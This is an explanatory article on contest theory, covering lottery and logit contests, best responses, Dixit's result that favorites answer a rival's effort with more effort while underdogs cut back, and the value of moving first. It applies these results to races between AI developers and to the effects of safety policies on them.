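# How favorites and underdogs respond to a rival's effort, and what this means for AI safety policy

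## What is a contest, and who counts as the favorite?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends effort to raise its chance of winning a prize, and the loser does not get its effort back. Firms in a patent race all pay for research, but only one gets the patent. Workers put in long hours for a promotion that only one of them will get. In *Strategy in contests*, a survey of the field, Konrad also counts litigation, election campaigns, military conflict and sport as contests. Effort can be money, time, computing power or anything else a side gives up to improve its odds.

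The theory matters for AI safety policy because developers of advanced AI compete in roughly this way. Here, a safety policy is a measure that lowers risk but makes a developer's progress slower or more expensive. Such a policy changes how much effort that developer makes, and its rivals may then change their own effort. According to Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, the favorite, meaning the side more likely to win, responds to a rival's extra effort with more effort, while the underdog responds with less.

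### The lottery contest

A contest success function is the rule that turns the efforts of all sides into each side's probability of winning. The best-known one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 studied firms competing for political favors. In its simplest form, which Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, also takes as a starting point, a side's probability of winning is its share of total effort. Effort then works like raffle tickets, hence the name "lottery contest". If side A spends $x$ and side B spends $y$, A wins with probability

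$$p_A = \frac{x}{x+y}.$$

The fraction is undefined when neither side spends anything, so theorists usually give each side an even chance in that case. (Lagziel argues that the lowest possible effort should be one unit rather than zero, at least when the lottery contest represents a tournament with random performance.) The choice makes no difference below, because both sides always spend something.

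Suppose winning a lottery contest is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, and each unit of effort costs 1. If A spends 30 and B spends 10, A has a three in four chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 75 minus the 30 it spent, or 45. B has a one in four chance, so its expected payoff is 12.5 minus 10, or 2.5.

The numbers 100 and 50 are effective values. A side's effective value is how much more winning is worth to it than losing, divided by its cost per unit of effort. Only this ratio matters for the side's choice, so a developer that gains 200 from winning and pays 2 per unit of effort faces the same choice as one that gains 100 and pays 1. A consolation prize for the loser affects the choice only by making winning worth less relative to losing.

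Many contests differ from a raffle in that doubling a research budget need not have the same effect as doubling the number of tickets. A logit contest allows for this by using an impact function, which converts each side's effort into impact and rises with effort. A side's probability of winning is its share of total impact. *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (Klunover and Morgan, 2019) assumes that the impact function has constant or diminishing returns, so each further unit of effort adds no more impact than the last. The lottery contest is the special case in which impact equals effort. Tullock's family of functions raises effort to a power $r$, and a higher $r$ makes differences in effort matter more. With efforts of 30 and 10, A's chance of winning is 75 percent at $r=1$ and 90 percent at $r=2$.

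### Best responses and equilibrium

A side's best response is the effort that serves it best, given its rival's effort. In the lottery contest it takes only a few lines to find. Write $V_A$ and $V_B$ for the effective values. A wants to maximize

$$\frac{x}{x+y}V_A - x.$$

One more unit of effort raises A's chance of winning by about $y/(x+y)^2$. A should keep adding effort until that gain, multiplied by $V_A$, has fallen to the cost of the unit, which is 1. This gives

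$$V_A\,y = (x+y)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \sqrt{V_A\,y} - y.$$

If B spends more than $V_A$, the formula turns negative and A's best response is to spend nothing. Suppose B spends 11.1. A's best response is then $\sqrt{100 \times 11.1} - 11.1$, or 22.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 44.4. Spending 15 would give it 42.4, and spending 30 would give it 43.0, so moderate mistakes reduce A's expected payoff only slightly.

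B faces the same problem with its own value, and its condition is $V_B\,x = (x+y)^2$. In a Nash equilibrium each side's effort is a best response to the other's, so both conditions hold at once. Their right-hand sides are equal, so $V_A\,y = V_B\,x$: the two sides spend in proportion to their effective values. Putting this back into A's condition gives the equilibrium efforts,

$$x = \frac{V_A^2\,V_B}{(V_A+V_B)^2}, \qquad y = \frac{V_B^2\,V_A}{(V_A+V_B)^2}.$$

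Each side's effort is its own value squared times its rival's value, divided by the square of the sum of the two values. A's probability of winning is $V_A/(V_A+V_B)$.

With values of 100 and 50, A's effort is $500{,}000/22{,}500$, or 22.2, and B's is 11.1. A wins with probability two thirds. After subtracting effort, A's expected payoff is 44.4 and B's is 5.6, so A has twice B's effective value and eight times its expected payoff. Klunover and Morgan use the same contest with values of 2 and 1, which gives efforts of 4/9 and 2/9, the efforts above divided by 50.

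Klunover and Morgan also warn that the calculation lets each side choose any amount of effort, while real commitments often come in lumps. For example, a country may need only a few aircraft to contain a distant crisis, but it needs an aircraft carrier to get them there. In another of their examples, scaled up to values of 100 and 50, each side must choose an effort of 5.6, 10 or 33.3. No pair of these choices is stable. If B picks 10, A prefers 33.3; B then drops to 5.6; A no longer needs 33.3 and drops to 10; and B goes back up to 10. When the two sides value the prize differently, as here, the equilibrium calculated for continuous effort may be a poor guide to a contest with a few large steps.

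### Why a contest can stand for a research race

Some natural models of research work like raffles. Suppose a sponsor will pay for the best design of some device. Each unit of effort produces one independent attempt, and the quality of each attempt is random, with the same distribution for everyone. If A makes 22 attempts and B makes 11, each of the 33 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 22/33, its share of the total effort.

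A race to be first can work the same way. Suppose each side's breakthrough arrives at random, with a chance in any given month that is proportional to that side's effort. Then the probability that A succeeds before B is again A's share of total effort.

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, made this kind of link precise. According to Klunover and Morgan, the paper shows that innovation tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to a contest with a particular logit function, in which effort comes in whole units. This means that the games give players the same expected payoffs for the same choices, so results about behavior in one also apply to the others.

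However, the equivalence holds only for particular models with strong assumptions. In the race just described, past work does not accumulate, so a side that has searched for five years without success is no closer than one that has just started. The formula also changes if the prize loses value with delay. Gama and Rietzke (2019), in *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*, model patent races by adding a constant $R$ to the denominator, so that A's probability of winning is its impact divided by the sum of $R$ and both sides' impacts. They call $R$ the discount rate, and a positive $R$ also allows for the possibility that nobody wins. With $R$ at 15 and efforts of 22.2 and 11.1, A would win 46 percent of the time and B 23 percent, so neither would have a probability above one half.

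Not all patent-race models behave like contests. Gama and Rietzke point to a model by the economist Xavier Vives that is closely related to the logit contest, but in which every firm's best response rises with its rivals' effort, whether the firm is ahead or behind. The contest is a defensible and convenient model of a research race, but anyone who applies it to a real race is making an uncertain assumption about how research works.

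### Favorite, leader and first mover

In a two-sided contest, the favorite is the side with a probability of winning above one half at the efforts in question, and the underdog is the side with a probability below one half. Which side is the favorite can therefore change with the efforts. In the example, A is the favorite in equilibrium. If B's effort were 30 against A's 22.2, B would be the favorite, with a 57 percent chance of winning, even though that much effort would be a bad choice for B.

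The leader is the side with more technical capability now, and the laggard is the side with less. The leader is not necessarily the favorite, because capability is only one of the things that decide who is likely to win. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a contestant's strength, which is how much an extra unit of effort achieves, from its motivation, which is the value it puts on the prize. A weaker side that values the prize enough can put in more effort than a stronger one.

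A contest model can represent a side's existing capability as a head start, the impact that side has before it exerts any effort. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a family of logit functions with head starts from a few general principles, partly to answer the complaint that earlier work added them ad hoc. The derivation needs at least three contestants, so for two sides the head start is still something of an assumption. In the simplest version, a side with head start $b$ and effort $x$ has impact $b+x$.

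If A has a head start of 15, the equilibrium conditions are the same as before, except that $b+x$ replaces $x$. A's total impact is still 22.2 and B's is still 11.1, so A still wins with probability two thirds. But the head start provides 15 of A's 22.2 units, so A spends only 7.2 while B spends 11.1. The favorite now spends about a third less than its rival, and anyone judging by current budgets would mistake B for the favorite.

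With a larger head start of 30, A's best choice is to spend nothing. B spends 8.7, and A wins 77 percent of the time because of its past work. Yu, citing earlier work on contest design, notes that head starts partially substitute for effort. In this example, each unit of head start replaces one unit of A's effort until A's effort reaches zero.

Suppose instead that B starts with 5 units and A with none, while the prize is still worth 100 to A and 50 to B. B is now the leader. It spends 6.1 on top of its head start, A spends 22.2, and B wins only one time in three. The leader is the underdog because A values the prize so much more. This is probably not the usual case, since a technical lead tends to improve the odds, but it shows that a ranking of capabilities is not enough to identify the favorite.

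A head start also makes the odds depend on the total effort as well as the ratio between the two sides' efforts. In the plain lottery contest, doubling both efforts doesn't change the probabilities. With A's head start of 15, doubling the efforts of 7.2 and 11.1 would cut A's chance from 67 to 57 percent, because the fixed 15 units would be a smaller share of the total.

The order of moves is a separate matter. The first mover is the side that commits its effort first, regardless of which side entered the field earlier, and the second mover sees that commitment before choosing its own effort. A laggard can be the first mover, for instance by signing a binding contract for years of computing power before the leader decides what to do. In the example with values of 100 and 50, both sides choose at the same time, so there is no first mover.

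### Strategic complements and substitutes

Two filling stations face each other across a road. When one cuts its price, the other loses customers and usually does best to cut its price too. Two bakeries on a market square each decide in the morning how many loaves to bake. When one bakes more, the price of bread falls, so the other earns less from an extra loaf and usually does best to bake fewer.

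Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) drew the distinction behind these two cases in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. They asked whether more aggressive play by one firm, such as a lower price or a larger output, raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, meaning what they gain from being a little more aggressive themselves. The firms' products are strategic complements if it raises that gain, as with the filling stations, and strategic substitutes if it lowers it, as with the bakeries. A rival's aggression hurts a firm in both cases, but the firm's response depends on how that aggression changes its gain from being more aggressive itself.

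Bulow and colleagues show that either case can occur in both price competition and quantity competition, depending on how customers respond. With some demand curves, for example, the second bakery would do better to bake more. This is why both examples include the word "usually".

In a contest, effort is likewise a strategic complement for a side if more effort by its rival raises that side's gain from its own extra effort, and a strategic substitute if it lowers that gain. The definition applies to each side separately, so effort could be a complement for A and a substitute for B in the same contest.

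When one side of a contest slows down, the other might speed up or slow down too. Suppose that A and B start at 22.2 and 11.1, as before, and that A then adopts a safety policy and cuts its effort. B might increase its effort, because each unit of effort now adds more to its chance of winning. It might instead reduce its effort, because it can now keep its one-in-three chance with less. If B adopts the policy instead, A has the same two options, and nothing so far shows that it would respond as B did.

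## Why does the favorite push back while the underdog backs off?

In the lottery contest where A, the favorite, values the prize at 100 and B, the underdog, values it at 50, A spends 22.2 and B spends 11.1. At those efforts, one more unit is worth exactly 1 to each side, which is what it costs. If B adds a unit, A's next unit becomes worth 1.027, so A gains by adding effort too. If A adds a unit instead, B's next unit becomes worth 0.985, so B gains by cutting back. Effort is therefore a strategic complement for A and a strategic substitute for B. Dixit found the same pattern in a much larger class of contests.

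### One side's complement is the other's substitute

Write $p(x,y)$ for A's probability of winning when A spends $x$ and B spends $y$. One more unit of A's effort raises this probability by about $\partial p/\partial x$, which is worth $V_A$ times as much to A. Differentiating again, this time with respect to B's effort, shows how B's effort changes A's gain:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\left(V_A\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\right) = V_A\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

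The cost of A's effort drops out because it doesn't depend on what B does. The last factor is the cross-derivative of $p$. Effort is a complement for A if this derivative is positive and a substitute if it is negative.

B wins with probability $1-p$, so the same calculation for B gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(V_B\,\frac{\partial (1-p)}{\partial y}\right) = -V_B\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

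The same cross-derivative appears in the other side's payoff with a minus sign. Both sides place a positive value on winning, so whenever effort is a complement for one side, it is a substitute for the other. If the cross-derivative is zero, a small change in one side's effort does not affect the other's gain from extra effort.

A two-sided contest therefore can't work like the filling stations, which both answer aggression with aggression, or the bakeries, which both answer it with restraint. Gama and Rietzke point out that this kept economists from analyzing contests with some standard tools of game theory, which they had mainly applied to games where best responses slope the same way throughout.

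### The sign in a logit contest

The argument so far doesn't tell us which side has the complement. According to Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, Dixit thought that "little can be said" about the cross-derivative in general, so he worked with two particular families of contests. One was the logit contest, and the other was a family in which the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts. (Kirkegaard extends the result to a wider family in which luck affects both sides in the same way.)

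For the logit contest, let $f$ be A's impact, which rises with $x$, and let $h$ be B's impact, which rises with $y$. A wins with probability

$$p = \frac{f}{f+h}.$$

Differentiating with respect to A's effort gives the probability that A gains from one more unit:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = f'\,\frac{h}{(f+h)^2}.$$

Here $f'$ is the impact that one more unit of A's effort adds. B's effort enters this expression only through $h$. Differentiating the fraction with respect to $h$ gives

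$$\frac{1}{(f+h)^2} - \frac{2h}{(f+h)^3} = \frac{f-h}{(f+h)^3},$$

and one more unit of B's effort changes $h$ by $h'$. Putting the pieces together,

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x\,\partial y} = f'\,h'\,\frac{f-h}{(f+h)^3}.$$

Everything except $f-h$ is positive, so the sign depends only on $f-h$, which is A's impact minus B's. This difference is positive exactly when A has a better than even chance of winning. Effort is therefore a complement for the favorite and a substitute for the underdog, as Dixit showed.

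In the lottery contest, impact equals effort, and the cross-derivative is $(x-y)/(x+y)^3$. With efforts of 22.2 and 11.1 it is 0.0003. Multiplied by A's value of 100, this means that each unit B adds raises A's gain from its next unit by about 0.03. Multiplied by B's value of 50, with the sign reversed, it means that each unit A adds lowers B's gain by 0.015. (A's gain rose by only 0.027 in the opening example because the effect weakens slightly over a whole unit.)

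*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) does the same calculation for Tullock's family. For every positive power $r$, the cross-derivative is positive exactly when A spends more than B, so $r$ affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

The favorite and the underdog respond differently because a rival's effort has two opposing effects. When B increases its effort, B's share of total impact rises, so A has more to win back. But total impact also rises, so each unit of A's impact makes up a smaller fraction of the total. If B's impact grows by 1 percent, the first effect raises A's gain from extra effort by a percentage equal to A's probability of winning, and the second lowers it by a percentage equal to B's. If A has a two-thirds chance of winning and B has one third, the net effect is that A's gain rises by a third of a percent. At the same odds, a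 1 percent increase in A's impact lowers B's gain by a third of a percent.

All this assumes that one side always wins. In Gama and Rietzke's patent race, a constant $R$ in the denominator makes it possible that neither does. Effort is then a complement for a side only if its impact exceeds its rival's impact plus $R$, which again means a chance of winning above one half. With $R$ at 15 and efforts of 22.2 and 11.1, neither side meets this condition, so effort is a substitute for both. A side that is more likely to win than its rival may therefore still back off if its chance of winning is not above one half.

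### Effort matters most when the contest is close

A's gain in probability from one more unit of effort can also take the form

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = \frac{f'}{f}\,p\,(1-p).$$

With A's own effort fixed, $f'/f$ is fixed too, so B can affect A's gain only by changing $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when the odds are even, 0.22 when A's chance is two thirds, and 0.09 when A's chance is either 90 or 10 percent. An extra unit of effort therefore does little for a side that is almost certain to win or lose.

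When B pushes harder, A's chance of winning falls from two thirds toward one half, so the contest becomes closer and A's effort matters more. When A pushes harder, B's chance falls from one third toward zero, so the contest becomes more one-sided and B's effort matters less.

When a rival pushes harder, a side's gain from effort rises or falls depending on whether the push brings the odds closer to even. The economists Drugov and Ryvkin describe a common shorter explanation, known as the discouragement effect: a weaker side has a lower chance of winning, and so less to gain from effort. That explanation is incomplete, because A's chance also falls when B pushes harder, yet A's gain from effort rises.

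The claim about close contests also depends on A's own effort staying fixed. If A's effort varies and B's is fixed in a lottery contest, each unit A adds raises A's chance of winning by less than the one before, including the unit that draws level with B. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, shows that a power $r$ above 1 produces increasing returns at first, but they always end before the two efforts are equal. At $r=2$ they end when A's chance reaches 25 percent. Hirshleifer found this implausible for battles, where he thought a side gains most when its forces grow from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger.

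### When the gap in effort decides the contest

Hirshleifer distinguished the ratio form, in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two efforts, from the difference form, in which they depend on the difference between them. Tullock's family of contests, which includes the lottery contest, has the ratio form. Efforts of 20 and 10 give the same odds as 200 and 100 in the ratio form, but the same odds as 200 and 190 in the difference form.

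The difference form is like a sales competition in which each side's result is its effort plus luck. A wins if its lead in effort is larger than B's advantage in luck. One more unit of A's effort changes the outcome only if A would otherwise have lost narrowly. If small differences in luck are more common than large ones, a narrow loss is most likely when the two efforts are equal.

In symbols, $p = G(x-y)$, where $G$ is the probability that B's advantage in luck is below the gap. Let $g$ be the density of that advantage, meaning how likely it is to lie near a given number. Then A's gain in probability from one more unit is $g(x-y)$, and

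$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x\,\partial y} = -g'(x-y).$$

If the density $g$ is symmetric with a single peak at zero, like a bell curve, it rises to the left of zero and falls to the right. The cross-derivative is therefore positive when A spends more than B and negative when A spends less. Effort is again a strategic complement for the favorite and a strategic substitute for the underdog.

Hirshleifer's own version uses the logistic curve,

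$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-y)}},$$

where a higher $k$ makes a given gap more decisive. With $k$ at 0.08, one more unit of effort adds 2.0 percentage points to A's chance when the efforts are equal, 1.7 points when A is 10 units ahead and 0.6 points when A is 30 units ahead. This contest belongs to both of Dixit's families, because it is also a logit contest with impact $e^{kx}$.

The sign is the same as before, but the equilibrium is different. Hirshleifer notes that at any pair of efforts, one more unit adds the same probability for A as for B. Since A values winning at 100 and B at 50, that added probability can't be worth exactly 1, the cost of a unit, to both sides. So if the unit cost is constant, there is no equilibrium in which each side picks a definite, positive effort. With $k$ at 0.08, A spends 22.0, B spends nothing, and A wins 85 percent of the time. Hirshleifer adds that Dixit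 appears to have wrongly assumed that every logit contest has an equilibrium with both sides active. The sign result still holds, because it applies at every pair of efforts, but it may describe a situation that the two sides never settle into. If the cost per unit rises with effort, there can again be an equilibrium with both sides active.

Ewerhart (2021) explains in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that a side with enough at stake matches each extra unit of effort from its rival with one of its own, which preserves a fixed lead. When keeping that lead takes more effort than it is worth, the side drops to zero at once instead of backing off gradually.

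This can leave the two sides without a stable pair of efforts. With $k$ at 0.1, A would spend 20.6 against an idle B, but B would then prefer to jump to 30.3. A would answer with 50.9, B would give up, and A would return to 20.6. In the equilibrium that Ewerhart calls insurgency, the weaker side randomizes its effort. With these numbers, A spends 21.2, while B spends nothing about 96 percent of the time and 30.8 otherwise. The underdog therefore mostly stays out and occasionally makes a large surprise effort, rather than slightly reducing its spending.

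### The hump-shaped best response

Responses are smoother in the lottery contest. For a side with value $V$ that faces rival effort $y$, the best response is $\sqrt{Vy}-y$. Wärneryd (2010) derives the same formula in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*. The table shows the best response for both sides and the resulting chance of winning.

| Rival's effort | A's best response | A's chance | B's best response | B's chance |
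|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 16.0 | 80% | 10.1 | 72% |
| 11.1 | 22.2 | 67% | 12.5 | 53% |
| 12.5 | 22.9 | 65% | 12.5 | 50% |
| 22.2 | 24.9 | 53% | 11.1 | 33% |
| 25 | 25.0 | 50% | 10.4 | 29% |
| 50 | 20.7 | 29% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If you graph a side's best level of effort against its rival's effort, the curve is a hump. When the rival makes little effort, a little is enough to win most of the time, and more would be wasteful. As the rival tries harder, the side also tries harder to protect its good odds. Past a certain point, the prize no longer justifies keeping up, and the side reduces its effort until it quits.

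To find the peak, take the slope of the best response,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{V}{y}} - 1,$$

which is zero when $y = V/4$. The side's own effort is then also $V/4$. A spends most when B spends 25, and B spends most when A spends 12.5. At the peak the efforts are equal and the odds are even, so the side is the favorite everywhere on the rising part of the hump and the underdog everywhere on the falling part.

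At the equilibrium efforts of 22.2 for A and 11.1 for B, A is on the rising part of its hump-shaped best-response curve and B is on the falling part of its own. A's slope there is $\tfrac12\sqrt{100/11.1}-1$, or $+0.5$, so if B spends one more unit, A's best response is to spend half a unit more. B's slope is $\tfrac12\sqrt{50/22.2}-1$, or $-0.25$, so if A spends one more unit, B's best response is to spend a quarter of a unit less.

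The same slopes apply to cuts in effort. In this contest, if B spends one unit less, A spends half a unit less, so a small slowdown by the underdog also slows the favorite. If A spends one unit less, B spends a quarter of a unit more, so a small slowdown by the favorite speeds up the underdog. The slopes also determine how a side should use the chance to commit its effort first, which was Dixit's original question.

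A's response is twice as large as B's in units of effort, but A also exerts twice as much effort. In percentage terms, B, the underdog, responds more. If A's effort rises by 1 percent, B's falls by half a percent. If B's effort rises by 1 percent, A's rises by only a quarter of a percent.

Each slope measures how one side responds to a fixed change in its rival's effort. If B spends more because its costs have fallen, B will also adjust to A's response, so the final efforts will differ from those the slope alone would give.

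The incentive to respond can also be weak. Suppose B raises its effort from 11.1 to 16.1. If A does nothing, its expected payoff falls from 44.4 to 35.7. If A makes its best response, adding 1.8 units of effort, its payoff is 35.8, a gain of less than 0.1 over doing nothing. A developer with other priorities could therefore leave its effort unchanged and lose almost nothing by doing so.

### The sign belongs to a pair of efforts, not to a player

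Dixit identified the favorite by the odds at the Nash equilibrium. Kirkegaard instead defines which side is the favorite and whether effort is a complement separately for each pair of efforts. This matters because a side can switch between favorite and underdog as efforts change.

Suppose that winning becomes worth 200 to B instead of 50, while A's value stays at 100. In the new equilibrium, B spends 44.4 and A still spends 22.2. But A is now the underdog, with a one in three chance of winning, and the slope of its response to B's spending has changed from $+0.5$ to $-0.25$, even though only B's value changed. Someone who saw A raise its spending when B did in the first contest might conclude that A is a competitive organization that always fights back, and would then wrongly expect it to do the same in the second.

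A large enough change in effort can also reverse the roles. In the example with values of 100 for A and 50 for B, if A cuts its effort from 22.2, B raises its own from 11.1 until both are at 12.5 and the odds are even. If A cuts further, B becomes the favorite and starts cutting too. Once A's effort is below 5.6, B's is lower than it was at the start. The slope of $-0.25$ therefore correctly predicts B's response to a small cut, but for a cut this large it wrongly predicts that B's effort will rise.

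When both sides value the prize at 100, each spends 25, which is the peak of its response curve. The curve is flat there, so neither side responds to a small change by the other. A large change in either direction makes the other side spend less. If one side doubles its effort to 50, the other drops to 20.7, and if the first side instead halves its effort to 12.5, the other drops to 22.9.

In a logit contest, the sign of a player's slope depends on impact, which includes any head start. In the earlier example, a head start of 15 lets A exert less effort than B, but A's slope is still $+0.5$, so A would increase its effort if B did.

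## Does it pay to commit first?

Dixit originally asked what a side should do if it can fix its effort before its rival chooses. Each side does better when its rival tries less. A favorite that moves first commits to more effort than it would if both sides chose at the same time, because the underdog responds by cutting back. An underdog that moves first commits to less, because the favorite then cuts back too.

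### How a first mover uses its rival's response

When both sides choose at the same time, A, the favorite, puts in 22.2 units of effort and B, the underdog, puts in 11.1. One more unit from A would bring it no net gain if B's effort stayed the same. But if B sees the extra unit before choosing, B cuts its own effort by a quarter of a unit. Each unit B cuts raises A's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, which is worth 2 to A, so committing to the extra unit gains A about 0.5.

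B gains by committing to less effort instead. If it commits to one unit less, it saves 1 and loses about 1 in expected winnings. A then cuts its effort by half a unit, and each unit A cuts is worth 0.5 to B, so B gains about 0.25.

Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, sets out the general condition. If $U_A$ is A's expected payoff and A moves first, then

$$\frac{dU_A}{dx} = \frac{\partial U_A}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial U_A}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dx}.$$

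The direct effect of A's effort on A's payoff, $\partial U_A/\partial x$, is zero at the simultaneous equilibrium. Commitment adds the second term, which is the effect of B's effort on A's payoff multiplied by the slope of B's best response. For A this term is $-2 \times -0.25 = +0.5$. The same calculation for B gives $-0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$, which is negative, so B gains by committing to less effort.

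Dixit's conclusions about commitment also hold in the wider family of contests that Kirkegaard studied.

### Both orders in the running example

Suppose B moves first and spends $y$. A's best response is $10\sqrt{y}-y$, so total effort is $10\sqrt{y}$ and B wins with probability $\sqrt{y}/10$. With a prize worth 50 to B, its expected payoff is

$$5\sqrt{y} - y,$$

which is highest at $y = 6.25$. A then spends 18.75.

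If A moves first and spends $x$, B's best response is $\sqrt{50x}-x$, as long as $x$ is no more than 50. A wins with probability $\sqrt{x/50}$, and its expected payoff is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{x}{50}} - x.$$

This is highest at $x = 50$, which is exactly the point at which B gives up.

| Order of moves | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | A's chance | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
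| Simultaneous | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| B (underdog) first | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 75% | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| A (favorite) first | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |

When B goes first, it makes less effort, and its chance of winning falls from 33 to 25 percent. B is still better off by 0.7, because it loses 4.2 in expected winnings but saves 4.9 in effort. A gains 11.8, because its chance of winning rises and it also makes less effort.

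The favorite doesn't always drive the underdog out. If the prize is worth 80 to B instead of 50, A commits to spending 31.25 and B still spends 18.75. With rivals this close, moving first barely raises A's payoff, from 30.9 in simultaneous play to 31.25.

### Which side would choose to go first?

Economists used to justify studying simultaneous contests by arguing that everyone wants to move first, so all sides would commit as early as possible and end up choosing at the same time. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, describe how two papers undermined this argument. These were *Strategic Behavior in Contests: Comment*, by Baik and Shogren (1992), and a 1993 paper by Wolfgang Leininger.

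Both papers added an earlier stage in which each side decides when to move. Suppose A and B each announce "early" or "late" and must stick to it. If they announce the same time, they choose their efforts simultaneously. B should announce "early" whatever A does, because it gets 5.6 instead of 0 if A is early, and 6.25 instead of 5.6 if A is late. Since B will be early, A should announce "late", which gives it 56.25 instead of 44.4. The underdog therefore goes first, and neither side would prefer a different order.

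A would rather move second than first, because an underdog that moves first has a reason to hold back. But A still prefers moving first to moving simultaneously, as the older argument assumed.

Total effort falls from 33.3 to 25 when the sides choose this order, but it would rise to 50 if the favorite had to go first. According to *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), Leininger proved that total effort falls in contests of Tullock's type more generally when the sides choose the order. In lobbying, this reduction benefits society because effort spent on capturing a political favor is mostly waste.

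The agreement about who goes first depends on one side responding to more effort from its rival by raising its own, and the other by cutting back. If both would cut back, as they can in a patent race that may end without a winner, each side wants to commit to more effort before the other does. Both then move early, so the old argument for simultaneous play holds in this case.

The order can also change if effort damages the prize, as when two countries fight over territory. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, show that the two sides may then choose to move at the same time, or the favorite may go first. As in the earlier result, a side that goes first commits to less effort than it would if both moved at once.

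### Large commitments can overturn the rule

Dixit's result covers only small departures from the simultaneous equilibrium. Between identical rivals, both response curves are flat at that equilibrium, so a small departure gains nothing. If A and B both value the prize at 100, a first mover would choose an effort of 25, the same as in simultaneous play.

Possajennikov proved that commitments of any size are equally pointless between two identical rivals if the impact function has constant or diminishing returns. (With three or more identical rivals, a first mover does gain, as Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, explains.)

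With strong enough increasing returns, however, a side can gain by committing first against an identical rival. Baye and Shin showed this in a 1999 comment on Dixit's paper, for values of Tullock's power $r$ above $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) and up to 2. Suppose $r = 1.5$ and the prize is worth 100 to each side. If they move simultaneously, each spends 37.5 and has an expected payoff of 12.5. If one side first commits to 53, the rival stays out because anything it spent would exceed its expected winnings. The first mover then wins the prize and nets 47.

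Looking only at small departures from the simultaneous effort can miss gains from larger ones. At $r = 1.2$, which is outside Baye and Shin's range, committing to slightly more or less than the simultaneous effort lowers a side's payoff. But committing to an effort of 64 drives the rival out and raises the side's payoff from 20 to 36.

An underdog can do the same if it is close enough to the favorite. Suppose $r$ is 1.5, A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 90. In simultaneous play, B spends 33.5 and has an expected payoff of 7.9. If B can move first, it does best by committing to about 53, which makes A give up and leaves B with 37. B becomes the favorite by committing to more effort than it would spend in simultaneous play. A would also like to go first, for the same reason, so the two sides no longer agree on the order.

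Dixit's advice to underdogs is therefore most reliable when returns to effort are constant or diminishing. In a research race that one big push can decide, an underdog that can commit may do better by making that push.

### Rivals who dislike unequal odds

So far each side has cared only about its own winnings and costs. *Distributional Preferences in Probabilistic and Share Contests* (Hoffmann and Kolmar, 2013) considers sides that may also be inequality averse, meaning they dislike a gap between the two sides' expected winnings even when they are ahead. Such aversion can reverse the advice that the underdog should go first.

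Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, but a unit of effort costs A 1 and B 2. The effective values are still 100 and 50. A is selfish, while B dislikes inequality and feels worse by 25 percent of the gap when behind and 40 percent when ahead.

If A goes first, it does best by committing to an effort of only 2.5. The inequality-averse B matches that effort because it dislikes pulling ahead, whereas a selfish B would respond with 8.7 and become the favorite. Each side then has an even chance of winning, and A's payoff is 47.5. A would get 39.1 if B went first, and 32.7 in simultaneous play, where A's effort would be 24.5. B also prefers A to go first, because it gets even odds with little effort.

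Probably few AI developers feel this way about their rivals. The example depends heavily on B's reluctance to get ahead, and Hoffmann and Kolmar cite evidence that young, well-educated people care almost exclusively about being behind rather than ahead. Still, a first mover needs to know what its rival wants as well as how strong that rival is. If A committed to 2.5 and B were selfish, A's payoff would be 19.9.

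### A commitment must be visible and hard to undo

A commitment influences a rival only if the rival sees it. Most models assume that the second mover sees the first mover's effort perfectly and for free. Morgan and Várdy instead assume that the second mover has to pay a fee to see it. In their contests, commitment then loses all its value, however small the fee.

The running example shows why. Suppose B goes first and is supposed to spend 6.25. A can work this out, so it has no reason to pay to observe B's effort, and it spends 18.75. But if A isn't looking, B would do better to spend 11.9, which raises its payoff from 6.25 to 7.5. A can work that out too, so it won't cut its effort to 18.75. The only efforts consistent with this reasoning are 22.2 for A and 11.1 for B, the same as in simultaneous play. Morgan and Várdy note that Kyle Bagwell had found a similar problem in 1995 for first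 movers whose rivals sometimes misread their actions.

This conclusion is probably too strong for real contests, because it assumes that A can predict B's choice exactly. A rival that is unsure of B's costs or aims has a reason to look. Even in theory, commitment can recover its value if the rival has something to learn:

- Morgan and Várdy find that commitment keeps its full value if the rival can pay a small enough fee to see what the effort achieved, rather than the effort itself. A long jumper can't work out in advance how far an opponent will jump, because luck plays a part, so it is worth watching.
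- Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the rival buy a more or less precise signal. A favorite that goes first can then preserve the value of commitment by randomizing its effort, which gives the underdog a reason to pay for information.

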